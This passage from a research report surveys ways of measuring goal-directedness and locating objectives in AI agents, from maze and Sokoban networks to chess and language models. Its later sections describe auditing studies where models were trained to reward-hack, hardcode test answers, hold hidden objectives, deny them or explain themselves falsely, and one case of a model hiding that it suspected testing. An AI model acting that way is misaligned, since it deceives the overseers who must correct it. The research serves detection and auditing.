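GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance)

The goal-directedness (GD) score has the same form as normalized faithfulness, with random action as the floor and the best performance the agent's abilities allow in place of the intact network's performance. In an invented example, a model builds towers averaging 16.2 cm, random choices give 15.0 cm, and the model's abilities would allow 16.5 cm. Its GD is (16.2 − 15.0)/(16.5 − 15.0) = 0.8, even if a more capable model could reach 18 cm.

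Full capability is the difficult part to estimate. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, measuring as often as it liked, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building the towers despite distractions and disrupted actions, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

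Most of the eight Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. All eight have long since been superseded. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before continuing.

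No model built the two towers perfectly when it had to both plan and execute, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high goal-directedness (GD) because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had lower GD because they could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly but did no better than the others at the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

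Long prompts can impair a model's performance, so the researchers also had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single long context. The models generally did better than on the full task, which suggests that length was not the main cause of their lower performance there.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. A model that held back on both would look less capable than it is and could still get a high GD. GD also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measurement. A low GD may therefore mean that a model is pursuing another objective, which a measure of its total goal-directedness would have to include.

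### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They start with cases where the definitions fail. If the grid contains no cheese, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that wanders. They accept that such technical problems could be fixed, and that Everitt and colleagues' method might help. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 in these cases. That makes sense if the score measures evidence, because behavior that can't affect an outcome is no evidence of wanting it.

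Their next premise is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that eats cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can distinguish some of these goals, for example by offering the mouse a different food. But two descriptions that predict the same behavior in every possible test can still give different counts of objectives, since one observer may list a single goal where another lists three.

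Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the models assume one agent in a passive environment. If two mice each respond to the other's choice, the causal diagram contains a loop, and the usual calculation fails. Dividing time into steps removes the loop when each mouse reacts to the other's previous move, but the computation needed to model what each mouse thinks the other is thinking still grows very quickly. That limits what anyone can compute, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

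Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent doesn't help, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for anything yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers that saw only the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. This is weak evidence about agents. They concede that their choice of classifier may explain the failure, and a probe that reads one agent's activations has an easier job than a classifier that must work across hundreds of separately trained networks. In the mouse example, a test with a yellow block and no cheese would show whether the mouse is looking for cheese or for anything yellow.

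Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Orseau and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they call their own definition relative to the observer. But a relative score need not be arbitrary. A circuit's faithfulness also depends on the prompts, the floor and the ablation, and researchers who agree on those can check each other's results. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures this way if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. Their argument is much stronger against an unqualified claim to cover all of an agent's goal-directed behavior, because that total has no definite size until someone specifies the situations, the outcomes that utility may depend on and the class of utility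 functions.

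## Explaining an agent's actions by goals found inside it

Several objectives can fit the same behavior, so some researchers look inside an agent for a representation of its goal. What they find can support three different claims:

- The goal can be decoded, which means a researcher can read it from the network's activations.
- The goal is causal, which means editing its representation changes what the agent does.
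- The goal is sufficient, which means it accounts for the agent's actions, given the agent's abilities and what it knows about its surroundings.

Suppose a delivery robot's network stores a destination. A probe might read the destination perfectly, and editing it might always send the robot to the new address. But if the robot also spends a third of its day driving to a charger it doesn't need, the destination doesn't explain those trips.

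Researchers have tested these claims mostly on agents that play games or move around grids. Some language models have been trained by researchers to conceal a goal, but these agents have not.

### A maze network with two goals

Langosco and colleagues trained a network with 3.5 million parameters to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for what represents these goals inside the network.

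They first tried to predict the network's choice from the maze alone. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese improved the prediction even after controlling for the number of steps, although only the steps should matter to an agent whose goal is to take the shortest route.

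About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each a coarse 16 × 16 picture of the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out 11 channels by eye that are active wherever the cheese is. They replaced the activations of these channels with ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 11% shows that the channels carry some information besides the position of the cheese.

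The researchers could also redirect the network without using a second maze. They raised a single activation in one channel, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how reliably it followed, they removed the cheese, chose each square in turn as the target and calculated

path score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

Here *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities of the right move at each of the *n* steps on the shortest path to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. These scores are not success rates, since a network that scores 0.695 on a ten-step path has only a 2.6% chance of following it without a wrong move, although it may still arrive after a detour. The edits worked less well for targets far from the network's usual route to the top right. Putting real cheese on the target square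 worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

The channels may represent a belief instead of a goal. A grid that is active where the cheese is could give the rest of the network the cheese's position, whether or not the network is going there. Editing the grid would then redirect a cheese-seeking agent by changing where it believes the cheese is, without changing its goal. One of the team's experiments fits this reading. They measured how the presence of cheese changes the activations. When they subtracted that change, the network often behaved as if there were no cheese, but adding the change a second time did not make the network seek cheese more.

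Two follow-ups suggest that the network's goals don't correspond neatly to channels. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found channels in the last convolutional layer that indicate a direction to move. These channels point to the cheese when it is in the top right block, but often point to the top right when it isn't. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found that an agent with several targets selects among them by suppressing activity in certain regions of the grid, not by giving each target its own channels, so counting channels would be a poor way to count such an agent's goals.

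Mini and colleagues did not report what share of the network's ordinary moves the 11 channels explain. The 82.4% figure is for predictions based on the maze's layout, which a researcher could make without looking inside the network.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no procedure for searching future moves, but it plays as though it plans ahead.

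The researchers guessed that such a plan would consist of facts about individual squares. They trained linear probes to predict two of these facts from the activations at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The probes can also predict that either event will never happen. They did far better than similar probes given only the board. When their predictions are drawn as arrows, the arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, which gave it more time to compute.

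To test whether the plan causes the moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the routes are two ways for the agent to walk to the boxes. In Box-Shortcut levels, they are two ways to push one of the boxes to a target. The researchers added a probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares along the short route, and a direction for an arrow to those at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with results for random directions of similar size in parentheses.

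| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut | Box-Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Their success rate also varied enormously from one direction to another. The trained probes did much better, especially in the last layer. The results show that an experimenter can replace the agent's plan with a different one, which the agent will usually carry out. In their main results, Bush and colleagues do not report what share of ordinary moves the decoded plan accounts for.

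In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how an agent with the same design builds its plan. They found that no probe is needed to read the plan, because individual channels represent it directly. If a "right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. Some channels represent moves in the near future and others represent later moves, so the agent can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions.

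The agent builds its plan in four overlapping steps:

1. It marks short path segments next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these segments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and prefers to continue straight.
3. Where a segment hits an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase it, so another path can form.
4. Where two directions compete at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

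Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as holding the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen plan channels. They also tried to make the agent take a particular wrong action in 10,000 situations. Editing the planned moves of the boxes and the agent worked in 88.1% of them, and editing the channels that hold only the next action worked in 99.7%. But the next-action channels come just before the output, so controlling them explains little about why the agent chose the action.

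This is one of the most detailed accounts of any agent, but the team could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Like Bush and colleagues, they measured the effects of edits rather than the share of normal moves the account explains.

### Is a plan a goal?

A plan is a series of moves toward a goal, and the same plan can serve different goals. An agent whose decoded plan is to push a box along a path to a target might want the box on the target, but it might instead want to end the level quickly or to stand where the last push leaves it.

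How the Sokoban agent builds and changes its plans is better evidence of its goal than any single plan. Bush and colleagues found that the agent forms sensible new plans when walls appear or disappear during a level and when there are more boxes and targets than it saw in training. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that the backward paths start at targets. Together, these results support the claim that the agent's planning is organized around getting boxes to targets.

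Taufeeque and colleagues go further and argue that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. In their view, the plan channels work somewhat like a value function, since targets make nearby moves more attractive, obstacles make them less so, and the agent picks the most attractive path.

This learned value function differs from the reward used in training, which deducted 0.1 for every step. The plan channels don't represent the length of a path. The agent usually takes the shorter path because segments grow at a fixed speed, so the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. Because the preference for shorter paths comes from the timing of the agent's search, examining its activations would not reveal a "use few steps" objective, even though an observer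 would reasonably list that among the agent's objectives.

The goal an agent receives can also differ from the quantity that guides it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent whose input includes the state it should reach. The agent headed for places that resembled that state in its internal representation, and it often detoured through them on its way to the goal even when a shorter path was available. The hypothesis that the agent is trying to reach the goal would predict where it usually ends up, but not the detours.

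### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the network plays well even without the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines whether the network itself considers future moves. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a sequence is the network's own next move after the opponent's reply.

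A probe predicted the third move's destination from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Patching the activations at that square lowered the log odds of the right first move by as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding squares where a large effect was expected anyway, the most important other square had less than a third of this effect. One attention head carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing the single attention value that connects those two squares, out of about 1.5 million values, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

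These results come from about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker network didn't. Jenner and colleagues chose them as positions likely to need look-ahead and don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The results therefore don't measure look-ahead in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, but the importance of future moves depended heavily on the set of puzzles.

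In a later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) came closer to measuring coverage by examining puzzles that the network gets wrong. They converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move and found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", hard puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output did not. The network solved 23,601 hard puzzles selected by nearly the same rules, so the final output was wrong on about 27% of the hard puzzles that some layer solved.

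The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and zeroing the same attention value made the right move less likely. But the network usually chose a quiet move over a sacrifice or another forcing move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, so they shifted the activations in a direction that made the opponent's threats affect the network's moves less. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

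The recovery shows that a preference for safety can override look-ahead, but it may not be the only cause. On a general set of puzzles, the same shift also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than uncover suppressed answers. The shift caused the network to solve 519 new puzzles and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

The forgotten puzzles show that the first two claims can hold even when an explanation's coverage is incomplete. The right plan was present in the network and affected the probabilities of its moves, but the network still played something else. An explanation that mentioned only look-ahead would mispredict the network's move in every one of these puzzles.

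### A language model in grid worlds

The studies discussed so far measured how well researchers could decode or edit a plan. Arghal and colleagues also measured how well decoded information predicts ordinary actions. GPT-OSS-20B, the model from their key-and-door experiment, received each grid as text and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes.

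They first compared each move with the best moves available. The share of optimal moves fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to superficial features of the layouts.

A bad move can come from a wrong belief. If the model represents the goal as being on the left when it is on the right, moving left is a mistake but still an attempt to reach the goal. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe to decode whether the model represents each square as a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was less accurate for walls.

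The researchers then calculated the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Suboptimal moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
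| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

The decoded map and the goal together account for 82.5% of moves. Replacing the decoded map with the real grid raises this slightly, to 86.9%, so decoding the map did not improve prediction overall. It did help explain the agent's mistakes, because the decoded map accounts for 57.9% of these moves and the real grid by definition predicts none of them.

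Arghal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the figure needs a comparison with chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a random move would often fit an unrelated map. A map decoded from a different grid would be a suitable control. Of the moves that did not fit the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were optimal on the real grid, depending on its size, so the model must often use information that the probe misses.

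The fit improved when the researchers let the map contain several possible positions for the agent and the goal. The map then accounted for more moves than the real grid did. The better fit may reflect real uncertainty in the model, but extra positions also make more moves count as correct. For example, if ten possible goals are scattered around an agent, almost any move leads toward one of them.

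There is little evidence that the decoded map causes the moves. The team patched in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different position. Patching one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once always changed it, but that replaces so much of the computation that it resembles giving the model a different prompt. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's accuracy on the map also fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode.

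The goal in the prompt also failed to explain some systematic behavior. In the experiment with a useless key, most of the model's few suboptimal moves went toward the key. In another test, where two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key. The hypothesis that the model is trying to reach the goal can therefore predict nearly every move and still miss an attraction to keys that a second objective would explain. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because they usually help in games.

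### Which claims the studies support

| Study | Decoded | Causal | Share of ordinary actions explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues, maze | Position of the cheese | Yes, but edits redirect the network less well than real cheese does | Not reported |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Future moves and pushes | Yes, in 56–99% of test levels | Not reported |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | The same, in single channels | Yes, in 88% of situations for box and agent moves together | Not reported |
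| Jenner and colleagues, chess | The network's next move but one | Yes, in selected puzzles | Not reported |
| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | The same, in puzzles the network fails | Yes, but other preferences override it | Not reported |
| Arghal and colleagues, grid worlds | Rough map with agent and goal | Not shown for the decoded map | 82.5% of moves fit the map and the goal |

The evidence for causation is strongest in Sokoban, where the edits target specific moves and the researchers understand much of the mechanism. Only one study measures the share of ordinary actions that a goal accounts for, and its causal evidence is the weakest. None of the studies shows that a goal found inside an agent is sufficient to explain its actions.

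These researchers mostly decoded positions, maps or series of moves, which are not goals in the strict sense. They identified the goal by interpreting what the agent does with that information.

### Agreement with the wrong goal

Explainable reinforcement learning, the field that tries to explain trained agents to the people who use them, has a common measure for the third claim. It is the share of situations in which the explanation predicts the agent's actual action:

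agreement = correct predictions / all predictions

Agreement, like loss recovered, needs a baseline. In the maze study, the three distances predicted the network's destination 82.4% of the time, but always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. The distances therefore close (82.4 − 71.4) / (100 − 71.4), or 38%, of the gap between that baseline and perfect prediction.

The choice of situations matters as much as the floor. An agent in a corridor has only one sensible move, whichever goal it is pursuing at the other end. If 95 of an agent's 100 moves are in corridors, an explanation can get every real choice wrong and still reach 95% agreement. Mini and colleagues avoided this by concentrating on decision squares. A high score for single moves can also hide frequent disagreement about whole routes, because errors on single moves add up over a route.

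Reward decomposition offers a different kind of explanation. The designers divide the reward into named parts, and the agent learns to predict each part separately. The value of action *a* in situation *s* is then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Qₙ*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose a delivery robot scores each route by adding its values for speed, battery use and collision risk. A short route gets 8, −1 and −5, for a total of 2. A long route gets 6, −2 and −1, for a total of 3. The robot takes the long route, and the separate values explain the choice: the gain of 4 in safety outweighs the losses of 2 in speed and 1 in battery use.

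The parts always add up to the total, so the explanation is complete, but only as an account of the agent's predictions of reward in categories that the designers chose beforehand. It has no category for an objective that training produced by accident. Also, most agents, including all those discussed above, were not built to make separate predictions.

CoinRun, a platform game, shows how both measures can support the wrong goal. An agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which is its only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

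On the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the end" predict exactly the same moves. If one has 98% agreement, so does the other, and testing on another million such levels would not separate them. Reward decomposition would not help either, because the reward has only one component, labeled "coin". A probe trained on these levels to find the coin may learn to find the end of the level instead, and its accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

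Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere would barely lower the average score. The researcher has to score those levels separately and, within them, look at the moves where the two goals require different actions.

Mini and colleagues did this for the maze network at its decision squares and found that neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" was right by itself. They could tell because they already had both candidate goals in mind and could find mazes where the two conflicted.

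## Could any metric show that all objectives have been found?

Testing two known goals against each other, as Mini and colleagues did, is easier than showing that an agent has no *other* objectives, which means ruling out goals that nobody has thought of. That claim needs six premises:

1. Scope: there is a rule for which behavior counts as goal-directed, in which situations and toward which kinds of outcome.
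2. Prediction: the identified objectives predict that behavior nearly as well as any set of objectives could.
3. Causation: the objectives cause the behavior, so changing how the agent represents them changes what it does.
4. Removal: once someone disables the identified objectives, no goal-directed behavior remains.
5. Uniqueness: no rival set of objectives does as well.
6. Reach: all of this also holds on rare and unfamiliar inputs.

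If any premise is false, the claim fails. Suppose researchers conclude that the delivery robot's only objective is to deliver parcels. The objective "collect signatures" might predict the same routes, because every delivery ends with one. The destination they decoded might be a record that the robot keeps but never uses. The robot might also want to return to one particular garage, which would show only on a day without parcels.

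Removal is especially hard to test. Disabling an objective can damage the whole agent, and an agent that moves at random scores zero for goal-directedness. A fair test would need a control, such as checking that the robot can still carry out a new errand. Even then, searching for an unknown utility function gives only a lower bound on goal-directedness, so a score near zero might mean that the search missed the right function.

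### Which premise each metric supports

| Metric | Premise it can support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Devaluation test | Scope, for one action | The experimenter must know what the agent values |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) | Prediction | Depends on the outcomes and utility functions considered |
| Agreement with the agent's actions | Prediction | Rival goals may agree equally well |
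| Probe accuracy | None alone | The agent may not use what the probe reads |
| Loss recovered by a set of features | None directly | Measures text prediction, not objectives |
| Patching, editing and interchange interventions | Causation | Other causes may remain |
| Causal scrubbing | Causation | Errors can cancel in the average |
| Removing a circuit and searching for backups | Removal | Misses backups of parts nobody noticed |
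| Adding known rewards in many tasks | Uniqueness | Assumes an optimal agent and a free choice of tasks |
| Comparison with randomized networks | Uniqueness, weakly | Rules out only artifacts that untrained networks share |
| Random sampling | Reach | Bounds the failure rate only for similar inputs |
| Adversarial search | Reach, by finding failures | A better search might find more |
| Verifiers and proofs | Reach | Work only for small regions or very small models |

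No metric can establish the whole scope rule, because the rule is partly a decision about what to study. A high score for one premise can't make up for a gap in another. An agent's decoded goal might predict 99% of its moves, and editing that goal might change its behavior exactly as expected, but the agent could still have a second goal that appears only in unfamiliar situations.

In a small enough world, a researcher could come close to a complete account. The cliff grid has only 40 squares, so the researcher could check the agent's policy on every square and compare it with a wide range of utility functions. The conclusion would still apply only to that grid and to the outcomes those utility functions could depend on.

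### A coverage ratio

MEG measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than a uniform guess does. Dividing the score for the identified objectives by the score for a richer class of objectives gives a ratio:

coverage = MEG of the identified objectives / MEG of the best set in the richer class

This ratio is an illustration devised for this report, and MacDermott and colleagues do not propose it. The richer class must include every weighting of the identified objectives, so the ratio can't exceed 100% if the search is perfect.

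The mouse chooses the exit with cheese 90% of the time, and the cheese objective explains 0.368 nats per decision. Suppose that on about one trial in twelve the cheese exit smells of a cat, and the mouse usually takes the other exit. A utility function that includes both cheese and cats predicts just over 98% of its choices and explains 0.60 nats per decision. The cheese objective's coverage is therefore 0.368 / 0.60, or 61%, even though it predicts 90% of the choices.

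The choice of richer class can make the ratio meaningless. If the class contains only goals about cheese, coverage is 100%, even though the cat still affects the mouse. If the class also lets utility depend on which exit the mouse takes on each numbered trial, some function in it will fit every recorded choice, including the random ones. The denominator then rises to its maximum of 0.693 nats and coverage falls to 53%, but the extra 0.09 nats are noise.

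A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that an objective is missing. On the cliff grid with four goal squares, the policy was optimal for the real reward, but coverage is 18.9 / 35.4, or 53%, because a narrower goal predicts the agent's route better than the real reward does. With one goal square, the ratio is 110% because the search missed the best function.

Rare objectives also have little effect on the ratio, because it is an average. It could be close to 100% even if the hypothesis doesn't explain the one decision in which the agent transfers a customer's savings.

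For agents that follow instructions, the outcomes have to include the instruction. An assistant that books a train on Monday and a flight on Tuesday may seem to have no consistent goal unless utility can depend on what the user asked for. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score can be misleadingly low when nobody measures what the agent cares about. They suggest that reverse-engineering the network might reveal what to measure, and hope to try utility functions that take the network's internal activations as input.

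### Audits with a planted objective

Nobody has a full list of a trained agent's objectives to check these metrics against. Researchers can instead plant an objective and see whether auditors find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Part of the training used invented documents describing the behavior. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only send it prompts. The result therefore doesn't show how much interpretability helped and how much reading the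 training data did.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's geopolitical interests or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. Half of the copies learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all the copies not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. The agent investigated each copy and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

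The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it used only ordinary conversation. The most effective tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used another AI model to write many varied prompts, such as unfinished texts for the target to continue, and did not look inside the target model.

Interpretability tools helped on some models and hurt on others:

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of five interpretability tools |
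|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

The last group was the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across all tools. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

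Part of the problem was that the agent struggled to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behavior. The features did help on a model with a hidden opposition to AI regulation, where they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 audits to 8 of 16. Two of the tools that generated varied prompts led to success in 15 of 16 audits each.

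### What interpretability adds to questioning

An interpretability tool may seem useful only because the auditor didn't question the model well. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding in advance how honestly each model would explain itself. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car or violate a safety policy. Each copy followed a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten facts it received. They trained a third of the copies to explain their rule truthfully and a third to explain it falsely, and gave the remaining third no training in explanation.

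An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some tests it also received the model's explanation or the output of one interpretability tool. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
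| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model was the best method when the model was truthful. When it wasn't, RelP added about 4 to 5 points, while autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Auditors need tools that work when a model explains itself falsely, but RelP's gain is small for such a simple setting.

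The gain also depends on how difficult the rule is. With four relevant facts and no explanation training, RelP raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. That is close to the accuracy of always guessing the model's more common answer, which could be as high as 60%. RelP was much better at identifying which facts mattered than at recovering the rule that combined them. An auditor could likewise learn that monitoring affects an agent's behavior without learning how.

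Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help an ideal predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

*I* is the information, in nats, that the tool gives about the model's decision beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input provide. If *I* is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If a truthful explanation reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can add anything.

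Most tools added little because they mostly picked up what the model represented about its input rather than what drove its decision. In the car-buying task, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 55.5% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19.0% of the variation in gradient scores, but at most 2.3% for the other tools analyzed. An automated research agent then tested 78 variants over about 25 hours and improved on RelP by only 1 to 2 points.

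### Why one discovery does not end the search

A completeness claim requires finding all of a model's objectives, so an audit that finds one planted objective isn't enough to support it. If a model had three objectives and an auditor had an independent 58% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all three would be about 20%.

A clean audit is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective when detection rates are low. Suppose one model in five has a hidden objective and auditors never raise false alarms. If they detect 58% of these objectives, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of having one. At AuditBench's lowest average rate of 22.2%, the chance is 16%. These calculations assume that real objectives are as easy to find as planted ones.

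Even planting an objective in a model doesn't give researchers a complete list to check against. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an auditor may report a genuine problem that nobody planted. Researchers can use the benchmark to count the planted behaviors that auditors miss, but not the unplanted ones.

Planted objectives may be unusually easy to find. Researchers add them through brief, narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a network. An objective that develops throughout training might be spread more widely, and there might be no documents describing it. The lack of documents could matter a great deal, because having the target continue unfinished texts worked in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but helped much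 less on models trained on conversations.

An objective that influences much of a model's behavior could, however, be easier to notice than a narrow planted one, just as the auditing agent reliably identified flattery from ordinary conversation. Many of the planted behaviors are not objectives in this report's sense, because a model can flatter users, become more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, or follow one of Pando's rules without planning to bring anything about. Finding these behaviors is therefore indirect evidence about whether objectives can be found.

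Anthropic has also used interpretability to audit a model in which nobody had planted an objective. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. They applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these cases with other methods. On a separate benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents using the tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the training data.

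This shows that auditors can discover things nobody planted, but it gives no estimate of how much they missed. The descriptions also need checking, because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful wording. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can generate descriptions of thoughts that never occurred, and that an auditor can't trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it.

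### Should researchers aim for a complete account?

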